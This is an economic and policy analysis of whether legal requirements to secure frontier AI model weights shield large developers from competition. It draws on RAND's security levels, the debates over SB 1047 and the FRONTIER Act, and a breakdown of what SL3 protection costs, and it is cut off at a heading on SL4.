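# Do Security Requirements for AI Model Weights Protect Large Developers from Competition?

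## What weight security means and why it might favour large developers

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. An organisation with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model. Weight security means the technical, physical and personnel measures that protect the weights from theft or alteration. A growing number of laws and proposals would require developers of the most advanced models to take such measures. Critics object that protection costs roughly the same for a small organisation as for a large one, so established laboratories can pay for it but startups and universities cannot. They call the result a regulatory moat, meaning a rule that shields existing firms because newcomers cannot afford to comply.

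### What a thief gains

A rival who wants to reproduce a leading model needs the computing power, data and accumulated technique to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough computing power to run the finished model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the model before training. RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is hard to keep secret because an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

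A stolen copy therefore gives the thief most of what the developer paid for in training. The thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, but not the research methods that would produce its successor. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) treated those methods as separate from the weights and harder to guard, because a valuable secret can be a couple of lines of code.

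The problem also arises only for closed models, since anyone can download the weights that some developers publish. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which makes them attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Sceptics of new rules can fairly point to how few cases are known. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew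 of had never become public, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe.

A good part of the harm from a theft of model weights would fall on people other than the developer, which gives the law a reason to step in. If only the developer suffered, it could decide for itself how well to protect its property. Many of a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, are in the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how an adversary with a copy could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale, and how theft could also erase years of a country's technological lead. Thiergart considered the loss of safeguards much worse than the loss of the intellectual property.

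Economists call harm of this kind an externality. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend less on security than the public would want. Competition may make this worse. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) observe in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, that laboratories racing one another may think security slows them down, and may hold back from investing in it if they believe their peers are doing the same. This is the basic case for a legal duty, and it holds even if the duty also harms competition.

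### The five security levels

"Protecting the weights" can mean anything from using sensible passwords to keeping the weights in a fortified building. To make the discussion more precise, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, and grouped the defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

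| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software through which staff can use the weights with less risk of copying; an insider threat programme |
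| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top secret government material |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 should "likely" thwart its attackers, but that for SL5, the highest level, one could only plausibly claim that it thwarts most of them. In 2024 RAND also judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

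*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, tries to specify what SL5 security would involve. It describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, it calls for a network with no outside connections, buildings that follow the American government's specifications for rooms that hold classified information, and five grades of staff vetting. The draft concentrates on measures that an organisation must plan years ahead. An established laboratory can at least start planning, but a startup would probably find it harder to commission such a building years before it knew whether it would have a model that needed this protection.

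Actual practice is well below this. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few were perhaps doing some of SL4 and others were much lower.

The scale's biggest difficulty for small developers is that a developer a tenth the size of another cannot simply buy a tenth of the protection for a tenth of the price. The routes to the weights are largely independent, so strong protection on one does not make up for weakness on another. A laboratory with excellent software defences can still have its weights stolen through a forgotten spare copy.

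How much this matters depends on the security level. RAND notes that many organisations, including some outside frontier AI, already have many of the lower-level measures in place, and that cost and effort rise significantly at higher levels. SL4 also reduces productivity because it restricts how researchers can interact with the model. An argument that a security law would protect large developers from competition is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies which level the law would require, such as SL2 or SL4.

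RAND calls its security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts agreed closely only about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no measures would seriously hinder the most capable states. A law that copied SL4 would therefore make developers pay for measures whose value specialists still dispute.

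### Fixed costs, compliance costs and barriers to entry

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, as long as the firm stays in business. Guards at a data centre earn the same whether the model inside serves ten thousand customers or ten million. Suppose, with invented figures, that adequate security costs $20 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a laboratory that earns $2 billion and 40 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

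Economists also ask whether a cost is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot get the money back if it leaves the market. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, explains that if a newcomer could recover its outlay on leaving, it could enter whenever prices rose, take some profit and go. In theory, this threat would keep established firms from charging much above cost. The cost of a purpose-built secure facility looks largely sunk, much more so than the cost of renting one.

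A developer's compliance costs are only part of what it spends on security. In its guidance for officials who estimate the cost of regulation, the OECD (2014) counts only the incremental costs of meeting a rule as substantive compliance costs, which excludes anything a developer would have spent anyway. If a large laboratory already works at SL3 for commercial reasons, a law requiring SL3 therefore costs it almost nothing, while a newcomer that had planned to begin at SL1 must pay the whole difference. Defenders who say the rule adds little to leading developers' costs and critics who say it adds a great deal to everyone else's can both be right.

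A barrier to entry is, loosely, something that keeps capable newcomers out of a market or puts them at a disadvantage there. Economists have never agreed on a more precise definition, but two are dominant. Joe Bain measured barriers by how far established firms can keep prices above the lowest achievable average cost, over the long run, without attracting newcomers. Under his definition, any advantage over entrants that lets established firms do this is a barrier. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in the industry do not bear.

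In a small model in Schmalensee's paper, the two definitions give opposite answers. Customers buy a quantity equal to 1 minus the price. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. Production costs nothing, but an entrant must first pay a sunk cost F. With one incumbent and N entrants, the price settles at 1/(N+2) and each firm earns 1/(N+2)² before deducting F, so firms keep entering as long as F is smaller than 1/(N+2)².

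If the entry cost F is 0.05, two entrants join the incumbent and earn 0.0625 each, and the price is 0.25. A third entrant would stay out because it would push earnings down to 0.04, below the cost of entry. If a security rule then adds 0.03 to everyone's costs, including the incumbent's, F rises to 0.08, only one entrant joins, and the price rises to 0.33. The incumbent's own spending does not affect the number of entrants. Stigler would find no barrier in either case, because the incumbent pays the same as the newcomer, while Bain would find a barrier in both cases and a higher one after the rule.

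Under Stigler's definition, a security duty that applies equally to every frontier developer is not a barrier to entry, even if it leaves few developers in business. It becomes one if the law exempts existing models or facilities, and arguably also if the incumbents grew to their present size before the duty existed and so never had to pay for it when they were starting out. Under Bain's definition, the duty qualifies as a barrier much more easily, perhaps too easily, since the cost of chips and electricity would qualify by the same reasoning.

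Bain's definition is the more useful of the two for judging whether security rules protect large developers, because it bears on whether newcomers can still put pressure on incumbents. The FTC (2005), an American competition authority, reported that US courts have generally used definitions closer to his. It also cited the economist Dennis Carlton, who thinks that asking how an industry will behave over the next several years is more informative in a competition case than asking whether a barrier "exists". Neither definition fits universities well, since they mostly do not sell models. The issue for them is whether they can do the research at all.

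### The claim in four links

With these terms the critics' argument becomes a chain:

1. Rules require costly protection.
2. The cost is largely fixed.
3. Entrants cannot bear it.
4. Fewer rivals remain.

The critics' argument against frontier AI bills depends on all four links being true. Defenders of the bills mostly dispute the third, but they also object to each of the others.

Whether security rules are costly depends on what they require and when. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies begin by telling the government what protections they have. As the risks grew, the required protections could become more codified and stricter, and companies aiming for the upper levels of security might need support from their country's intelligence agencies. Defenders can say that the initial reporting duty costs little, but critics worry about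 the stricter requirements it could lead to.

The critics' position also contains a tension. Mitch and colleagues describe a common argument against government involvement, that developers already have commercial reasons to guard their intellectual property and the money to do it. If that were wholly true, a rule would cost these developers little, and any protection from competition would have to come entirely from the difference between the security incumbents buy voluntarily and what newcomers would buy.

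The cost of securing model weights is probably largely fixed because protection is hard to scale down, and I expect this to be most true at the higher security levels.

However, some security costs grow with headcount, especially vetting. A few of RAND's experts also wanted no more than the low tens of people to have access to the weights. A small laboratory may already meet that limit, but a large one would have to reorganise.

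Most of the dispute is over whether new developers can afford the required security. Defenders say that the rules apply only to developers above a legal threshold, and that an organisation that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to protect the resulting weights. Critics say that a newcomer must pay for security before it has revenue, and that a threshold that exempts small developers today may cover them later.

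Even if some entrants give up, the market may not have fewer serious rivals as a result. Defenders of security requirements can argue that the price of training had already excluded most of them. Critics can reply that an extra fixed cost excludes the one or two developers who would otherwise only just have managed to enter, as in Schmalensee's model.

Mitch and colleagues want stronger security, but they agree with critics that overly stringent standards may favour well-resourced companies and harm competition by creating barriers for smaller ones. They raise this as a concern and don't estimate the size of the effect. They also think strict requirements could slow the well-resourced developers themselves and give an advantage to competitors abroad, such as those in China, which weakens the claim that incumbents simply gain. One of their guiding principles is proportionality, which means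 matching requirements to a developer's level of risk and its capacity to comply. But of the four approaches they compare, they expect binding government standards for all developers of high-risk models to deliver the most security and also to burden the industry most.

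## The argument in the debates over frontier AI bills

The claim that safety rules would shield large AI developers from competition became a public argument in 2024, during the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill that February. It would have required developers of models with training costs above $100 million to test them for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors and take cybersecurity measures. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and the Assembly passed it 49 to 15 in late August (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

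By the end of 2026, the debate had moved to Congress, where it concerned a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. In both debates, people argued a great deal about who could afford to comply but very little about the cost of protecting model weights.

### The fight over SB 1047

Y Combinator, which funds and coaches early-stage startups, organised an open letter against the bill in June 2024. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, presented the letter as the voice of "Little Tech". *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) contrasted that phrase with the bill's explicit focus on the biggest models. The signatories feared that developers could go to prison for perjury if they failed to foresee misuse, that requiring developers to be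 able to shut models down would effectively ban open-source AI, and that companies would leave California.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed version of the moat argument. Under the bill, a developer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms its model might cause and whether its precautions might fail. The firm applied the fixed-cost argument to legal advice, reasoning that executives could not safely make such judgements without lawyers. Large software companies already employ plenty of lawyers, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel with what little money they had left after paying for computing power. The firm predicted that costs would rise for everyone, the market would become more concentrated, and "big tech" would benefit.

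Andreessen Horowitz also denied that the $100 million threshold spared startups, since several companies it funded had each raised well over that amount to train models. But the threshold applied to spending on a single model, not to money raised. The firm added that three models already exceeded another threshold in the bill, 3 × 10^25 operations, when none had 16 months earlier. That threshold applied only to the computing power used to fine-tune (further train) a model the bill already covered, while the firm's examples, Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4, had used that much in their whole training. The firm's broader point, that fixed thresholds cover more models as computing gets cheaper, still holds despite these errors.

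Some academics made a different argument, about access to other people's models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said the bill "might protect the Big Tech". Opponents feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing their models to limit their liability, leaving nothing for those who could not afford to train their own. The bill could therefore harm a university laboratory even if it placed no requirements on that laboratory. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, warned that startups would have less access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary ones. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open-source software and models, asked Wiener for changes to protect the open-source community.

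Academics were also among the bill's best-known supporters. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it created no licensing regime.

Critics disagreed about how the bill would hurt small firms. Andreessen Horowitz objected that it covered modified copies of large models, which startups depend on. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, described modified models as the kind that large companies favour and complained that the bill treated them too leniently. Both can't be right about who uses modified models, which suggests that at least one group started from the conclusion that startups would lose.

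Large developers mostly opposed the bill too. Rob Sherman, a policy executive at Meta, wrote to Wiener that it would undermine the ability of startups and small businesses to compete, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta, one of the largest developers in the world, was making the moat argument on behalf of its potential competitors. It also had its own interests at stake, because it published its models. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Sherman also complained of a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist" and of liability for what other people did with Meta's technology.

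Google expressed concerns in its own letter. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and IBM as fully opposed.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it thought the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. He mentioned startups only as part of the state's thriving industry, and did not argue that the bill would favour companies like OpenAI.

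Among the leading laboratories, Anthropic (2024) came closest to supporting the bill. It had asked for amendments in July. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning.

Wiener had already answered the startup investors in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that the bill required no licence, that perjury meant knowingly lying, and that a developer that left California would still be subject to the law if it did business there. He said the bill did not cover startups, because its threshold excluded every model that cost less than $100 million to train. He also stressed that the large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would do the safety testing.

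His answer about startups is convincing for most of them, since a company that builds a medical chatbot does not train a $100 million model. It is less convincing for the few startups that might challenge a leading laboratory, which matter most to the moat argument. They would have to cross the threshold to compete, so the bill would have covered them.

Large laboratories had already promised to do the testing, so the law would have added costs mainly for newcomers without a testing programme. Wiener cited the promise as reassurance about the burden on industry, but it gives some support to the claim that the burden would fall unevenly.

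Some of the critics' claims were wrong. Lovely shows in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz had claimed the bill would make developers prove that their models could not possibly be used for harm. The bill at the time required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Legislators later weakened the standard to reasonable care.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He wanted rules that took account of where a system was used and how sensitive its decisions were. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not adopt the moat argument. His objection to the threshold runs counter to the critics' position, because a law that followed it consistently would cover more small developers.

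### How much of the criticism concerned security

SB 1047 combined a duty to protect the model with several other duties. Critics objected to these duties for different reasons, most of which had little to do with theft.

| Objection | Who raised it | Connection with weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and perjury | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta | None |
| Certification and audits | Andreessen Horowitz | Indirect: an auditor could check security among other things |
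| Safety determination before training | A coalition including SIIA (2024), a software trade group | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | The investors feared that attackers could exploit the mechanism |
| Loss of open models | Meta, Li, AI Alliance | Thieves have no need to steal published weights |
| State law in place of federal law | OpenAI | None |
| Cost of cybersecurity | Andreessen Horowitz, once, in a list | Direct |

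Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter lists seven faults in the bill and adds constitutional objections. It mentions the cost of cybersecurity in one line, among duties that the firm thought too expensive for companies "just getting off the ground". The firm gave no figure for that cost and did not say which protections a startup could not afford.

The firm also worried that the bill would make developers less secure in two ways. It compared the shutdown mechanism to a backdoor in encryption and warned that competitors or criminals could use public records requests to obtain confidential material from developers' reports. Neither concern supports the claim that security itself is too costly. Legislators could have addressed the second by keeping the reports confidential.

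OpenAI did not complain about security costs in its letter, and Newsom did not mention them in his veto message. Wiener also left out weight protection when he told the investors what the bill's main duties were. We therefore can't infer much from the dispute over SB 1047 about whether a weight-security rule on its own would have met the same resistance. Critics may have thought the security duty was reasonable, or they may have focused on prison and liability because those alarmed them more.

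The general argument could still apply to security, perhaps more strongly than to the duties it was originally about. A startup can hire a lawyer for a few weeks, but it can't rent some parts of a high-security facility for such a short time.

The argument applies less well to liability. SB 1047 would have set penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, so developers with larger models would have faced larger fines. The cost of a secure building, by contrast, may not rise with the developer's size. Even so, a small company may struggle to survive a proportionate fine, and it may find insurance hard to buy.

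Licensing raises a different concern, because a regulator can refuse or delay a licence even if the applicant can afford to comply. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz appealed to a general fear of government control over AI development, but SB 1047 did not require permission to train or release a model. Evidence about licensed industries would therefore have been of little use in judging this bill, and it would be even less useful in judging a duty to keep weights from being stolen.

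### From California to Washington

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, gains control over rules meant to benefit the public and uses them to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state legislation that he said was damaging startups.

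Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had supported California's SB 53, which succeeded SB 1047 and exempted smaller companies from its main duties. SB 53 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was trying to burden startups in general, but a weaker one to the worry about a competitor that grows past $500 million while it is still far behind the leaders.

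Exemptions for small companies did not satisfy the White House either. In February 2026, it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's frontier AI bill, although the bill's heaviest duties applied only to developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

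Events in other states have since given some support to Sacks's complaint about influence. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over an Illinois law on frontier AI. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at the policy news service The Capitol Forum, said that the two companies had also helped shape New York's law, and that a federal bill modelled on these laws would therefore face less industry resistance. In July 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the approach as "reverse federalism", in which states would pass similar laws that would become a national standard before Congress acted.

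Companies can help draft a law without capturing it. Legislators have good reason to consult the few companies that train frontier models, since those companies know the most about how it is done. But established developers can easily steer a law towards practices they have already adopted, even without intending to harm anyone. Competitors that do not yet exist have no one to represent them in the negotiations. This could matter a good deal for weight security, because requiring one technical method rather than another might force a newcomer to rebuild its systems while leaving an incumbent's unchanged.

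Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the industry fund a standards body for advanced AI. Its effect on newcomers would depend heavily on its rules. If members paid in proportion to revenue, the largest developers would pay most of the cost, and a newcomer could use security standards that it had not paid to develop. If the largest contributors also chose who wrote the standards, they could make their own current practice the minimum. Industry funding doesn't by itself show that large developers control the body, but it is a reason to look closely at who votes and who may appeal.

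OpenAI and Anthropic both called for regulation in September 2026, with OpenAI asking for mandatory national rules. OpenAI had already said in the debate over SB 1047 that frontier regulation belonged in Washington, but its request for binding rules was new. The three bills in Congress that it endorsed in its 2024 letter would have backed a government safety institute, widened access to research resources and strengthened the AI workforce. As Kwon described them, none put a safety duty on OpenAI. The call for binding rules would look like confirmation to anyone who already suspected capture, but one would also expect it from a company that had become more worried about its own systems.

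### The dispute over the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft they released in June. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans. It does not list protecting model weights among the bill's main features.

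The sponsors had evidently prepared for the moat argument. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that the bill covered only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and left startups alone, because coverage depended on substantial spending on AI research and development. Franklin spoke about startups in general and said little about any trying to join that handful, so the same reservation applies as to Wiener's assurance in 2024.

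Most of the public dispute has been about whether federal rules should override state ones (preemption). As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of preemption often argue that small companies would find it harder than large ones to keep up with fifty sets of rules. This is another fixed-cost argument, used here to support a single national law. It is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because most startups fall outside the frontier laws.

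The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it can't be used to determine what a frontier developer would spend on security.

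Other critics thought the proposals too weak. One safety group said that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that the July bill was better but still needed major changes, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). And 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws, because they expected technology companies to use it to challenge state measures in court. Andreessen Horowitz had feared that strict rules would benefit large developers, but these critics feared that lenient rules would.

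The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026, and its text was still changing. It had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

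*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, so they had less reason to accept a compromise negotiated in the old Congress. If the old Congress did not pass the bill before the new one convened on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw openings for legislation on frontier models but expected divided government to leave its scope and timing uncertain.

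Some proposals for the next Congress are much closer to what critics of SB 1047 had warned about. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has outlined a law that would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. Companies valued at $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. This would be a full system of licensing and release review. Even if objections to it are sound, they give no reason to oppose a separate duty to protect weights.

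### What lobbying can show

People on both sides treat lobbying as evidence of what a rule would do. "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of why this is difficult. His example was a law against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because their legal competitors must close for the day. Politicians can use the Baptists' arguments in public while also pleasing the bootleggers, and the two groups do not have to cooperate.

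Yandle argued that the sincere group often cares mainly that a rule exists, while the group with money at stake pays attention to the details. The American clean-air law of 1977 is a common example. Environmentalists wanted less pollution from power stations, and coal producers in the eastern states wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. The resulting rules in effect made new coal-fired plants install equipment to remove sulphur, even when they could have cut pollution by burning cleaner coal from the west.

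AI policy has at least the outline of such a coalition. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. But the opponents of SB 1047 formed a similar coalition. Open-source groups and some academics objected on principle, and companies that would have had to comply objected for financial reasons. Some critics had both motives. Li's company had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Transformer noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, which would likely benefit from any barrier to competition.

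An incumbent's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence about its motives. Suppose someone thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be trying to shut out rivals or to be sincerely worried about theft. If the laboratory would support a security law in either case, its support should not change that estimate. Sacks's charge against Anthropic has this weakness, since he inferred a strategy from conduct that a worried company would also have shown. A laboratory can also have both motives, and its leaders may not know which matters more.

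Transformer reported that no Big Tech company publicly supported SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, although membership does not prove agreement. Anthropic later gave the bill guarded approval, and Elon Musk, who had recently founded an AI laboratory, supported it. The companies' early lack of support is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the moat claim, that the leading laboratories wanted the bill because it would protect them.

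Incumbents' opposition to the bill does not refute more careful versions of the argument. The bill combined many duties, and a company might have welcomed the security requirement but opposed the bill because of liability. Incumbents might also have preferred a federal law that they could influence more easily. And a rule can keep newcomers out even if every incumbent dislikes it, because incumbents may care more about their own costs than about competitors who have not yet appeared.

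This last point limits what evidence about motives can show, because a rule may destroy competition even if its supporters did not intend that, or turn out to be harmless even if they did.

A developer's positions on specific provisions, especially the amendments it requests, are better evidence of why it supports a security law than its general statements. A company that wants the law to protect it from competition can be expected to favor duties that cost its rivals more than itself, and to oppose changes that make compliance cheaper for everyone. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop pre-harm enforcement from a bill, which would have reduced the burden on every covered developer. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not seeking protection from competition, though it also stood to save money.

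Preemption is a similar test. A developer that wants strict rules to hold back its rivals has little reason to fight for a federal law that cancels stricter state ones. Trade groups that insist on such a law seem more likely to be trying to keep their members' costs down. Self-interest still explains their position well, but it is a different kind from the one Sacks described.

The exemptions a laboratory supports are also evidence of its motives, provided they cover plausible competitors. A laboratory gives up nothing by supporting an exemption for companies that will never train a frontier model. It would give stronger evidence by supporting more time to comply for developers that have just crossed the threshold, or a rule that lets newcomers meet the standard in rented facilities.

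One could compare the weight security a laboratory asks the law to require with the security it already has. A laboratory that has reached SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and industrial spies, and wants the law to require SL3 is asking others to spend money it has already spent. That requirement may still be justified. If the laboratory asked for SL4 before reaching that level itself, and offered to share its designs or let rivals use its secure facilities, it would be accepting a cost and helping competitors meet the same standard. A laboratory seeking protection from competition would have little reason to do either.

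## What it costs to protect model weights

The best-known guides to protecting model weights list security measures but not their prices. For several security levels, RAND (2024) specifies the size of the security team and the number of people who may have access, but it does not estimate a budget. A cost estimate therefore has to start from the measures. Whether these costs protect large developers from competition depends less on the total than on how each cost changes with the size of the developer.

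| Part of the cost | Examples | What it mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | A team on call day and night; specialists in state-sponsored attacks | Nothing, up to a minimum team size; above that, the number of employees |
| Hardened software and access controls | Interfaces through which researchers can use the weights without copying them | Very little; the design work is much the same for ten users or a thousand |
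| Vetting and insider-threat work | Background checks; monitoring of staff with access | The number of employees |
| Secure buildings and hardware | Guards, locked rooms, shielded racks | The number of sites and, for some hardware, the number of chips |
| Testing and audits | Outside experts who try to break in | The number of separate systems and sites |
| Lost research time | Waiting for approvals; working without familiar tools | The number of researchers |

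### SL3: staff, interfaces and screening

Below SL3, a small developer can buy most of its protection ready-made. At SL1, the security team may be a single person. At SL2, a developer that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider already meets the requirement for a guarded data centre. RAND advises organisations at these levels to rely on existing products, because security tools they build themselves are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to remove them. A developer that rents protection pays roughly in proportion to its use, so its fixed security costs are small.

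At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all employees, whichever is larger. The team grows in proportion to the developer above 480 employees, but any smaller developer needs the same 24 people, who would equal 16 per cent of a startup with 150 employees and almost half of a group of 50. At least one team member must have hands-on experience with the kind of attackers that states employ, and the team as a whole must have worked at several leading organisations, so a newcomer can't fill these posts with recent graduates.

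The most specialised SL3 measure concerns how researchers use the weights. Even authorised staff may not read them directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND offers three alternatives:

- The developer builds a small set of reviewed functions. One might accept text and return only the model's output.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much data comes out, for example to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
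- Researchers work freely on computers that have no outside connection, in a room where nobody may carry electronic storage in or out. RAND expects this to cost more and to be harder to extend to many people.

RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of the three. A developer has to rewrite such tools or confine them to the isolated room. A small laboratory must do all of this engineering work.

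The limit on outgoing data also protects large models better than small ones. In RAND's example, a researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. Suppose a model occupies 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight. A thief could keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a fairly good model, but one researcher would need about 20 years to take out the resulting 250 gigabytes. The same researcher could take out a model a twentieth of that size in about a year, so its developer would need a limit 20 times tighter for the same protection. RAND warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

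The cost of vetting staff depends more on the size of the workforce than other security costs do. RAND recommends background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It would also let no more than 100 people run arbitrary code under an output limit, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 copy the weights. A laboratory with 3,000 employees and one with 300 could therefore each have at most 170 people in these groups.

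Securing buildings adds a cost for each site. At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. RAND suggests hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for hidden devices. One guard post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, whether it protects ten racks of chips or a thousand. The machines that hold the weights must not run other organisations' work, which rules out the cheapest kind of cloud rental.

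Outside testing also has a high minimum cost. RAND calls for an elite, well-funded team that receives the system's design, its code and staff credentials, so that it can test what a disloyal employee could do. A small developer has fewer systems to test than a large one but still has to hire equally skilled people.

### SL4: less to rent and more to build

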